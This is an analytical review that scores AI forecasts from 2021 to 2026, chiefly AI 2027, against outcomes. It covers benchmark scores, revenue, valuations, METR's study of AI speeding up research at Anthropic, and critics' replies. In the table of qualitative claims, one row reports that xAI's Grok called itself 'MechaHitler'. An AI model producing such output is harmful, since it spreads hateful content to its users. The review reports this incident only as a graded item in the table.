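One of the three explanations Kokotajlo gave Collier for his successes was that he had extrapolated trends in model growth and spending from work such as Cotra's. This accounts well for his claims about training costs, but extrapolation also led to some of his failures. In 2021, many technology companies seemed to him to lean left and use moderation to influence debate. He assumed they would do more of this with better tools, and that the right would build its own internet in response. Instead, companies moderated less, and some of their leaders supported Donald Trump.

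"What 2026 Looks Like" forecast the technology by looking for the "obvious next step" at each stage. Once a model can predict text, developers can train it to write text as a chatbot. They can then have it write at length to reach better answers, and later combine several models. This order was right, and simply extending a graph would not have predicted it.

It is harder to say how far ahead of other informed people he was. In January 2022, five months after the essay, researchers at Google published a paper on having models reason in writing. Kokotajlo also recalled that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic had told him at the time that the essay seemed about right. He was far ahead of the general public, but may have been only slightly ahead of people inside the leading companies. The game-playing route had also looked like an obvious next step, since it combined the two most successful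 lines of AI research. The method therefore gives good candidates for what comes next but doesn't show which is right.

The order of events also doesn't determine their dates, and Kokotajlo conceded that he "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years". His successes included chatbots in 2022, revenue in 2023, longer reasoning in 2025 and assistants in 2026. If each could just as easily have come a year earlier or a year later, and the dates were independent, the chance of getting all four right would be (1/3)⁴, or about 1%. But the dates all depend on how fast companies were investing in AI, so a forecaster who got that pace right would probably get most of them right together. If that pace determined all four dates, he needed only one lucky guess, with a chance of one in three. His timing was not reliable for every event, since the Diplomacy date was more than two years off.

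### How many similar essays has everyone forgotten?

People remember Kokotajlo's essay partly because it turned out well. If many people wrote similar essays in 2021, one of them might have done well by chance. If there were 20 such essays, and each had a 5% chance of matching events as closely as his did, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The real number is unknown. AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) records two small workshops at which participants wrote such stories, but it collects only some of them, and AI Impacts had no systematic method for avoiding bias in the selection. Many of the stories may also be impossible to score on timing. One writer told Kokotajlo that their own AI story from that period deliberately avoided dates, partly because they didn't know enough to have a strong view on timing.

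Selection probably explains only part of the essay's success. AI newsletters were already linking to it in August 2021, before any of its dates had passed, so people had noticed it before they could know how accurate it was. It also made dozens of claims, several of them specific, and luck is much less likely to produce many correct claims than one. To settle the question, someone would have to collect the other stories from the two workshops and score them with the same rubric.

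## How accurate has AI 2027 been so far?

Events have broadly followed *AI 2027*, but more slowly than it depicted. In February 2026 its authors estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's speed, and in August they raised the estimate to 70–90%. In November they concluded that AI was speeding up its own development sooner than in the scenario. These comparisons cover only the opening chapters, because the scenario's decisive events happen in 2027.

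### The story up to the takeoff

Kokotajlo and colleagues published the scenario on 3 April 2025. It follows OpenBrain, an invented American company that leads the race to AGI, and its Chinese rival DeepCent. In the scenario, companies advertise AI agents as personal assistants in mid-2025, but few people use them, while specialised agents begin to change the work of programmers and researchers. By late 2025 OpenBrain is building the largest data centres in the world and has trained Agent-1, a model especially good at helping with AI research. In early 2026 OpenBrain improves its algorithms 50% faster than it would without AI assistants, and its valuation has reached $1 trillion.

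In AI 2027, China's leader begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026 and builds a huge data centre for DeepCent at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Late in 2026, OpenBrain releases a version of Agent-1 that costs a tenth as much. The job market for junior programmers is in turmoil, the stock market has risen 30%, and the US Defense Department has quietly given OpenBrain a contract.

AI 2027 then describes a takeoff, in which AI does more and more of the research that produces better AI. In the scenario, AI automates coding early in 2027. By the middle of the year, OpenBrain's research is running at ten times its normal speed, which leads to Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher. Superintelligence arrives by the end of the year.

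### Measuring the pace

AI 2027 has exact numbers in its footnotes and charts, so its authors could grade it with pace multipliers (the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the scenario) instead of counting hits and misses.

The valuation of the leading company is a simple example. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the story the leading company reaches $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI reached that figure in October. If the dates are mid-June and early October, the scenario allowed two and a half months and reality took six:

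2.5 / 6 ≈ 0.42

Progress was slower still on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models try to fix 500 real programming problems. The best score was 72% at the start, and AI 2027 predicted 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5% by then and 81% at the end of the year. If "mid-2025" means the end of June, the scenario had the score reaching 85% in three months. It still hadn't after nine, so progress was less than a third as fast as predicted.

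*Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, which the authors published in February 2026, covers these main quantities:

| Quantity | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion at the end of 2025 | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 (OpenAI) |
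| Coding time horizon | On course for a superhuman coder in March 2027 | 1.04 or 0.66 times the depicted pace |
| Software uplift | Rises throughout 2025 | At the end of 2025, about where the scenario started |
| Computing power | Grows rapidly | Mostly on pace |

Software uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up the software side of AI research. Computing power was mostly on pace, except possibly for the largest training run. Companies keep these figures secret, but the authors' best guess was that none had trained a substantially bigger model than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025.

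The overall score depends on how the individual scores are combined. The authors grouped their predictions into categories, averaged within each category and then combined the categories, which gave 58 to 66% depending on the details. Without the grouping, the 15 predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The ungrouped mean is higher because seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power. If those seven had been exactly on pace, the other eight would have averaged 53%, since (7 × 1 + 8 × 0.53) / 15 ≈ 0.75.

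AI 2027's authors preferred the lower range because computing power is an input. They were more uncertain about how capable AI would become with a given amount of it, and capabilities can be tracked directly. The choice is sensible, and it is reassuring that they made it while grading their own scenario, since it made the scenario look less accurate.

### One graph, two scores

The two scores for coding time horizon come from a mistake. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, measures this horizon as the time a person needs for software tasks that an AI can complete at a set success rate, here 80%. AI 2027's model forecast it in April 2025. Real progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of that model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as in the scenario.

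However, a graph the authors had shared mistakenly showed a steeper curve. Measured against that curve, the same real progress scores 0.66, so the wrong curve rose about 1.6 times as fast as the right one (1.04 / 0.66).

The 0.66 is the right score for judging what the public was told, because it comes from the graph readers saw. The 1.04 is better evidence of how well the underlying model worked. By 2026 the authors had built a new model, and they calculated that its predictions would have scored between the two if they had made them in April 2025.

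### What a slower pace does to the dates

The authors also used the pace to move the takeoff. In the scenario it runs through 2027, so it begins 21 months after April 2025 and ends after 33 months. Dividing by 0.65 turns these into about 32 and 51 months, which means late 2027 and mid-2029. Other values give these dates:

| Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | January 2027 | December 2027 |
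| 0.9 | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 0.75 | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 0.65 | December 2027 | June 2029 |

A small change in the pace shifts the predicted date a lot this far ahead. Raising the pace from 0.65 to 0.9 brings the end of the takeoff forward by 14 months.

The calculation assumes that the delay keeps growing in proportion to the time elapsed, which it might not. At a pace of 0.65, events had fallen about three months behind by the end of 2025. If progress had then matched the scenario's speed, the takeoff would start in about April 2027 instead of December. The authors instead expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in later years, and after adjusting for this they got a takeoff from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

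They had expected a pace somewhat below 1. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", so he thought slower progress was more likely. If Kokotajlo's median of 2028 means the middle of that year, it falls about 39 months after the scenario's publication. The same event in the story comes around October 2027, about 30 months after publication, so his implied pace would be 30/39, or about 0.77.

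### The revisions during 2026

The estimate rose during 2026. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that over the previous three to five months AI had improved at coding faster than they expected. In July they put the overall pace at 75% of the pace in AI 2027, and in August *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* gave a range of 70 to 90%.

Some of this increase came from a change in method. In August the authors stopped counting older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. Dropping the benchmark scores probably raised the result, because the SWE-bench prediction was far off, while dropping predictions about computing power that were on pace would have lowered it. Measuring how much progress sped up would require applying the same method to both dates.

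AI 2027's biggest error in August was its prediction that AI would become a more prominent issue for the public. The survey its authors had chosen to measure this showed no change. They still thought AI had become much more prominent and wondered whether they had picked a poor measure. They may have, but dropping the survey for that reason would mean changing the criterion after seeing the result, so the prediction should still count as wrong.

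### What METR found at Anthropic

Uplift, which had been far behind in February, is the hardest of the quantities to measure. In METR's randomised trial with early-2025 tools, programmers took longer on tasks when they could use AI. When METR repeated the study with newer tools, many programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR (2026) concluded that the new data were unreliable and probably made the speedup look too small.

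Estimates from surveys are much higher. Participants in a survey by METR (2026) estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast, though METR had some doubts about the size of these figures. In April 2026, Anthropic's employees reported an average fourfold coding speedup. METR (2026) criticized an earlier survey of Anthropic staff for its sample size and wording, and said that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

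Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a different approach that METR tried in the autumn, using Anthropic's internal data. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

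METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true ratio were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

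Readers cannot check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say that evidence had been removed and describe it in general terms, and it wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

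Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private about how much AI had sped up its research. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and said that exceeding two seemed plausible.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's results to estimate that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same answer, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. They calculated that the scenario reaches this level five months later, which led all of them to forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development.

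The figure of 1.7 is ahead of schedule, even though the scenario has an uplift of 1.9 by the end of 2026, because the 1.9 applies only to software. The 1.7 applies to all progress, including what comes from using more computing power. If software normally accounts for half of progress, a software uplift of 1.9 makes overall progress only 0.5 × 1.9 + 0.5 = 1.45 times as fast. To reach 1.7 overall, the software uplift would have to be 2.4.

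The result depends on which models are included. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4. If AI caused 80% of that, it would have contributed a factor of about 1.3, which would put events slightly behind the scenario under the same assumption about software. METR offered two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

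The finding also surprised the authors. In August, even their most aggressive model-based forecast put the chance of an acceleration this large by November at less than 4%. If METR is right, the authors' 2025 story was more accurate on this point than the forecasting model they built later.

### Marking the qualitative claims

AI 2027's authors judged in February that most of their qualitative predictions were on pace. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside check in autumn 2025, found events only about a month behind and every prediction for August 2025 essentially fulfilled by the end of September, but it overlooked the SWE-bench prediction, which was still unmet in December. A one-month delay on predictions made five months ahead also means that events moved at only 5/6 (0.83) of the predicted pace.

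Using the authors' own comments as evidence, a scorer might mark eleven of the claims like this:

| Date | Claim | What happened | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | AI assistants struggle to attract users | They did | 2 |
| Mid-2025 | Coding agents take instructions through Slack or Teams and work on their own | They worked more independently, but mostly not through those programs | 1 |
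| Mid-2025 | Agents are impressive but unreliable, and the best are expensive | Broadly right | 2 |
| Late 2025 | The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | The lead was 0 to 2 months | 0 |
| Late 2025 | The best new model is great at helping with AI research | It helped a lot with coding, less with other research | 1 |
| Late 2025 | Models are good at hacking and could help make bioweapons | OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their biological risk ratings, and models helped hackers | 2 |
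| 2025 | No unprompted incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 | xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of users | 1 |
| Early 2026 | AI automates a growing share of coding | It did | 2 |
| Mid-2026 | China's best models are about six months behind | The gap was about seven months | 2 |
| Mid-2026 | China merges its AI projects | It apparently did not | 0 |
| Mid-2026 | The leading company can keep out criminal hackers and disloyal insiders | Doubtful, though model weights may be safer than other secrets | 1 |
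| | Mean | | 1.27 |

Five of the eleven claims (45%) are fully right. Spicer gave the 2022 claims in Kokotajlo's earlier essay a mean score of 1.67. Those claims had similar lead times but were of a different kind from the ones scored here. The table leaves out the prediction that companies would write down rules for how their models should behave, because companies were already doing this when the scenario came out.

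The mistake about how far ahead the leading company is could affect the rest of the story. *AI 2027* splits into two endings when OpenBrain decides whether to slow down, and a company several months ahead can slow down for longer than one a few weeks ahead. One reader of the February grading doubted that any single company was ahead, since each was best at something different.

The same reader had expected from the story that companies would use their best coding models in secret for much longer, but thought they were releasing them after only about a month. Anthropic then used its Mythos Preview model internally for six weeks, from 24 February to 7 April 2026, before announcing it.

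AI 2027's clearest failure in 2026 was on China. The scenario correctly predicted how far behind China's models would be, but its authors wrote in August that the chapter's title event, "China Wakes Up", did not seem to have happened. AI Futures Project said its members were not experts on China but would probably have heard if the government had combined the country's AI projects.

### Claims that come due at the end of 2026

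| Claim for the end of 2026 | Latest value |
|---|---|
| The leading company has annualised revenue of $55 billion | Probably passed |
| The leading company is worth $2.5 trillion | $1.3 to $1.75 trillion (Anthropic, 19 November) |
| AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast | Probably passed at Anthropic, if METR is right |
| AI can do three-week coding tasks with 80% success | About 27 hours on 1 September, by one estimate |
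| The stock market rises 30% during the year | The year has not ended |
| The job market for junior programmers is in turmoil | Too vague to mark without a criterion |
| The Defense Department gives the leading company a contract | It gave contracts to several AI companies in 2025 |

The revenue entry is an inference. In spring 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualised revenue of about $60 billion, so the larger of the two had at least $30 billion. To reach $55 billion by December, it had to grow at about 2.5 times a year. In August the authors' median estimate of the leading company's growth was five to seven times a year.

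Anthropic's valuation will probably fall short of the scenario's $2.5 trillion. Its shares closed at about $97 on their first day of trading. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (The Straits Times, 2026) puts the company's value at about $1.75 trillion, while *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) puts it at $1.3 trillion. Dividing by the share price gives about 18 billion and 13 billion shares, so the two reports counted different shares. If the scenario's valuation grew at a steady percentage rate from $300 billion to $2.5 trillion, Anthropic's value corresponds to about 0.75 times the scenario's pace at $1.3 trillion and 0.9 times at $1.75 trillion.

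The target of three weeks of work is 120 hours, at 40 hours a week. If the coding time horizon keeps doubling every four months, 27 hours in September becomes about 53 hours by the end of December, less than half the target. The target is much harder under the newer AI Futures Model, in which a path at the scenario's speed reaches a time horizon of about a year by the end of 2026, so even within one team there is little agreement about what being on schedule would mean.

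### The critics and the authors' replies

Steve Newman, a technology entrepreneur who writes about AI, questioned the 65% figure in spring 2026. He argued that it mostly reflected factors such as benchmark scores and data centres, which don't directly measure what AI can do in the real world. He thought uplift was the most important part of the forecast, because the takeoff depends on AI accelerating its own development. The authors' own score for uplift was only 17%.

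Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that Newman had misread the number. They had lowered their estimate of how large uplift already was when the scenario began, which lowered the whole trajectory but left its slope about the same. As an invented example, suppose they had expected uplift to rise from 1.2 to 1.5 and now believed it had risen from 1.0 to 1.25. Uplift would have risen by 0.25 instead of 0.3, or 83% of the predicted increase. Measured from the scenario's original starting point of 1.2, however, it would have risen by only 0.05, or 17% of the predicted increase.

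Newman accepted the explanation and corrected his article. Still, the 17% was not just a quirk of the method, because AI 2027 misjudged how large uplift was on the day it was published. Uplift is the quantity that matters most for the scenario's takeoff. Nobody can observe it directly, so the authors had to estimate it, and the same difficulty applies to the November finding. If Newman is right about the importance of uplift, METR's result deserves to be taken seriously as evidence for the scenario, though Anthropic withheld much of the evidence behind it.

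The authors also pointed out that revenue had risen above the scenario's projection since February, and that revenue is closely tied to real-world usefulness. Newman agreed that the revenue was remarkable but thought it was low for systems as capable as the benchmarks implied, which suggested that businesses were finding them hard to use.

One of Newman's readers objected more broadly that *AI 2027* is really two stories, with fairly ordinary progress until early 2027 and an enormous jump afterwards, and that success with the first part does not make the second more likely. Newman had also written that people who expect an explosion and people who expect slower change make the same predictions until AI is very advanced. Lifland replied that those who looked carefully would see evidence beforehand, and Newman softened his wording to say that the predictions do not diverge "much". But in February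 the authors had also guessed that, even by the end of 2026, it would be hard to be very confident whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

In a more recent criticism, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam used data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own use of AI. He calculated that the time horizon in *AI 2027* was 111 times what OpenAI's models achieved on real internal work at 80% success, and 114 times Google's figure. His comparisons imply real horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the scenario predicted.

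Naam listed several replies he had received. One was that Anthropic might be far ahead of both companies, which is hard to check because Anthropic has published less data. Another was that some of the tasks might have been impossible, which could matter a great deal at an 80% threshold. If 15% of tasks were impossible, a model would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and it might manage that only on very short tasks.

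AI 2027's prediction was about METR's test, so Naam's data do not show that it was wrong, but they weaken the case for treating a long time horizon on that test as a sign that AI can take over research. METR has reached a similar view of its own measurements. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving quickly where a computer could check the answer but did worse where the work required judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

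## Did other AI forecasts of the same years do better?

Most other forecasts did worse than *AI 2027*. In 2025 and 2026, AI progressed faster than most researchers, professional forecasters and members of the public had expected, especially in mathematics, though more slowly than *AI 2027* depicted. The forecasters who came closest had expected fast progress from the start, and several of them made their forecasts without writing a story.

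### Situational Awareness

The best-known earlier forecast is *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that came out ten months before *AI 2027*. He wrote that "we are on course for AGI by 2027", meaning AI that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, but added that the error bars were large.

He made his forecast by counting orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The computing power used to train the best models was growing by about half an order of magnitude (3.2 times) a year, and better algorithms added about as much again, so training became about ten times as effective each year. He then added what he called "unhobbling", changes that let a model use abilities it already has. One such change was letting models reason at length before answering, which he thought might need only a little extra training. OpenAI released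 o1, which does this, three months later.

At least three people have since checked the essay claim by claim. An audit in June 2025 compared its numbers with public data and found that the data roughly supported the predicted pace. Four large American technology companies planned to invest about $320 billion that year, close to the $300 billion that Aschenbrenner's trend implied for the whole world. But the largest known training clusters had 100,000 to 150,000 advanced chips, while his trend implied 300,000. The audit estimated that algorithms improved by a factor of 1.6 to 6.3 a year (0.2 to 0.8 orders of magnitude), a range too wide to test his forecast.

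His clearest miss was revenue according to an evaluation in March 2026, and his claim about open models according to a scorecard that summer. On the scorecard, three predictions were on track, one was wrong, two were open and two were too early to grade. Anthropic's Claude did most of the analysis for the March evaluation and helped substantially with researching and drafting the scorecard. The scorecard also drew on both earlier checks, so the three are not independent.

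### One company or several?

Aschenbrenner asked when "a big tech company", such as Google, Microsoft or Meta, would be earning $100 billion a year from AI. He assumed $10 billion in early 2025, doubled it every six months and arrived at mid-2026, calling this a very naive extrapolation. That date is slightly early for these assumptions, which give $80 billion after 18 months and $100 billion after about 20.

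Aschenbrenner predicted that one company would reach $100 billion in annual revenue within 24 months. Anthropic, the largest AI company by revenue, was earning about $65 billion a year in September 2026. If its revenue tripled every year from then on, it would pass $100 billion in about February 2027, after 32 months, which gives a pace multiplier of 0.75. A scorer who counted OpenAI and Anthropic together would mark the claim right and exactly on time, because the writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reported that their combined revenue had reached $100 billion by July 2026.

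That makes the claim a near miss. One reader of the March evaluation pointed out that it came too early to call the claim a miss, because mid-2026 had not yet arrived.

### Did open models fade?

Aschenbrenner expected the leading companies to stop publishing their methods. He also expected open models, which anyone can download and run, to have "a much harder time competing", and a few American companies to be far ahead unless their secrets leaked. The companies did become more secretive, but according to the summer scorecard, the best open models, from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, were only three to six months behind.

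Readers of the scorecard objected that the best models are still closed and that investors evidently believe in the advantage. Both points are true, but Aschenbrenner predicted that the gap would grow. A better defence is that he made an exception in advance for leaks, by which he meant spies and employees passing on research secrets. But Chinese developers may have caught up partly through distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one and requires only access to a product. If anyone can copy much of a model's ability by using it, keeping the research secret protects a lead less than he thought.

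Under Arb's rubric, five of his claims might be marked like this:

| Claim | What happened | Correctness | Difficulty | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI masters GPQA, a test of PhD-level science, within a generation or two | Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.3% | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Nvidia's revenue for 2025 exceeds $200 billion | It did, in the financial year to January 2026 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| By 2027, AI is more like an agent or co-worker than a chatbot | Agents are in wide use | 2 | 3 | 6 |
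| One big company earns $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026 | Anthropic was at about $65 billion in September | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Open models fall further behind | They stayed within months of the best | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Mean | | 1.4 | 3.4 | 4.8 |

The mean product is higher than the 3.37 that Spicer gave Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, but five claims from a 165-page essay are too few to rank the two essays. The Nvidia claim is the most useful of the five because Aschenbrenner recorded a baseline with it, writing that stock analysts seemed to expect only $120 to $130 billion.

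Aschenbrenner's account of what would limit AI also holds up. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach credits him with naming electricity as the main constraint before that view was common in the industry. He expected high-bandwidth memory and chip packaging to be the tightest limits in the short term. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay had missed the memory shortage.

### The AI 2025 survey

In late 2024 the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked people to forecast the following year, and 421 took part. The research group Epoch AI analysed the answers with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Participants came mostly through social media and a newsletter. Many expected rapid progress, and half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

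| Measure | When people forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = expert's solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
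| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. The FrontierMath result is less impressive than it looks, because some people answered after OpenAI's o3 model, announced in December 2024, raised the best score from 2% to 24%.

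Revenue was the big surprise, at nearly twice the forecast. Part of the error came from the survey, because its starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year the true total was about $6.4 billion. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew about 4.8-fold, to $30.4 billion. Tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

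The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra finished third, although she had forecast only about $17 billion in revenue. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that she had been too optimistic about nearly every benchmark and much too pessimistic about revenue. This is the opposite of the usual complaint that AI does well on tests but disappoints in use.

In the survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were slightly less accurate overall than people who expected them later, but the difference was too small to mean much. They also gave higher benchmark forecasts. A year of benchmark results is weak evidence about when human-level machines will arrive, because someone can expect high test scores and still think that AI is decades from replacing workers.

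### Experts and superforecasters

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a three-year survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events). In early results described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the experts expected AI to have large effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about its speed.

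Expert forecasts greatly underestimated progress on FrontierMath. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the median expert forecast was a score of 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030. The best score reached 94% in September 2026, so AI passed the 2030 figure more than three years early.

Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and forecast a score of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. He described himself as more bullish than most, which fits his figure for 2030 but is hard to reconcile with the experts' 55% by 2027. The score had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, exactly the figure that participants in the AI Digest survey had predicted about eight months before Todd made his forecast.

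He made a similar mistake on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. His forecast of 23% by the end of 2026 was well above the average forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public, but the best score had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

Todd gave two reasons for these errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he didn't know whether that would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misjudged how test scores rise. While scores are low, steady progress multiplies them, so a model family that went from 2% to 4% is likely to go later from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. Forecasters who add a few points a year to a low score will soon underestimate progress.

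Some forecasts of slow change were right. Todd and most other panellists expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and it has had none.

### The forecasts that missed by decades

The largest errors concerned the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports a December 2024 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences. According to Todd, their median estimate for when AI would solve a long-standing problem of this kind was about 2054.

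In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier-Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. Todd wrote in October that AI seemed to have solved it, but that formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds, AI took 21 months to do what the researchers had expected to take about 30 years, a pace multiplier of roughly 17. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems.

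The researchers' estimate had not been getting more accurate. In the 2023 edition of the same survey, the figure was 27 years, or about 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. The respondents weren't all the same people, so a four-year shift may mean little, but a year of progress in AI had evidently not made the group expect a solution much sooner.

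Forecasters who answered later or specialised in forecasting came closer:

| Who | Asked | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | 27 years away |
| Metaculus, a forecasting website | Question opened in October 2024 | Median of December 2035 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | About 2054 |
| LEAP experts | 2025 | 60% chance by 2040 |
| Todd | From August 2025 | 7% chance by December 2027 |

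The questions differ in ways that affect the comparison. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) had only 17 forecasters, and it requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal, so it will resolve later than the problem is solved. The experts' figure, from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), also covers problems that AI only "substantially" helps to solve. That should have made a yes more likely, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that a quarter of the experts put the chance at just 30%.

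Todd called his 7% forecast "woefully off". If the Navier-Stokes solution holds up, the forecast's Brier score is (0.07 − 1)², or 0.86, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard exercises with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and making new discoveries.

A few people did predict it. In July 2025 the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt made a similar prediction, which the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". Five years earlier the researcher Christian Szegedy had noted that computers overtook people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, and concluded that they should overtake people at proving theorems by 2030. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that mathematicians took this for a joke, since it extended a line through two points, and adds that the forecast now looks conservative. Two points are still weak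 evidence for a trend, however, and people remember Szegedy's forecast because it came out right.

### Scoring forecasts before their deadline

In October 2026 Todd compared the main groups of forecasters over the previous 18 months. By his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He suggested that events the company heads expected in six months took six to 18 months, a pace multiplier between 0.33 and 1. He considered *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts.

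Todd's own forecasts were among those he graded, and he was harsh on himself. The more serious problem is that he graded in October many forecasts that were for the end of 2026. Events can prove a forecast too low months before its deadline, but they cannot prove one too high until the deadline arrives. For example, his own median of $225 billion for the revenue of leading AI companies may turn out too high, but he could not yet count it as an error. Underestimates therefore tend to make up a larger share of the errors in an early comparison than they will at the end of the year.

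The same problem affects Cotra's August check of her forecasts in Planned Obsolescence (2026). In January she had listed five tasks that she was about 80% sure AI would manage by the end of the year, and five harder ones at about 20%. By 13 August AI had managed two of the easier tasks, winning a Pokémon game and getting a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and could probably manage a third, writing a simple visual novel. Of the harder tasks, it had arguably managed one, research worthy of a top mathematics journal, though readers doubted it could write the paper without help. It was still far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests.

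Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. Yet her probabilities implied that AI would complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December. She thought AI was on track to complete the short-video task too. If it completes that one and no others, the totals will match what her ten forecasts implied.

### The State of AI Report's record

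The State of AI Report avoids this problem because its predictions all run for about a year and its authors grade them afterwards. Their grades come to 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if each partial hit counts as half.

Counting half credit, their accuracy has ranged from 44% for the 2018 predictions to 75% for the 2019 ones, and it has not improved steadily. Up to the 2024 edition, they did best on companies' products and behaviour (75%) and worst on geopolitics and investment (38% each). The two weakest subjects had only four predictions each, so changing one verdict would move a subject's score by up to 25 points.

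In some of their misses, they got the trend right but the company wrong, as with a prediction about Apple running AI on its own devices. They also wrongly predicted that investment in humanoid robots would trail off.

The State of AI Report objects to a coin flip as the baseline because many of its predictions are about unusual events, such as a particular takeover collapsing. The objection is right, but nobody recorded how likely other people thought those events were, so the 48% can't show whether the predictions took special skill. Of the eleven qualitative claims from *AI 2027* marked above, 45% were fully right, or 64% with half credit for partly right claims. That is close to the State of AI Report's record, though different people marked different claims.

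### Comparing forecasts of the same quantity

Few survey questions match *AI 2027* exactly. These are the closest comparisons:

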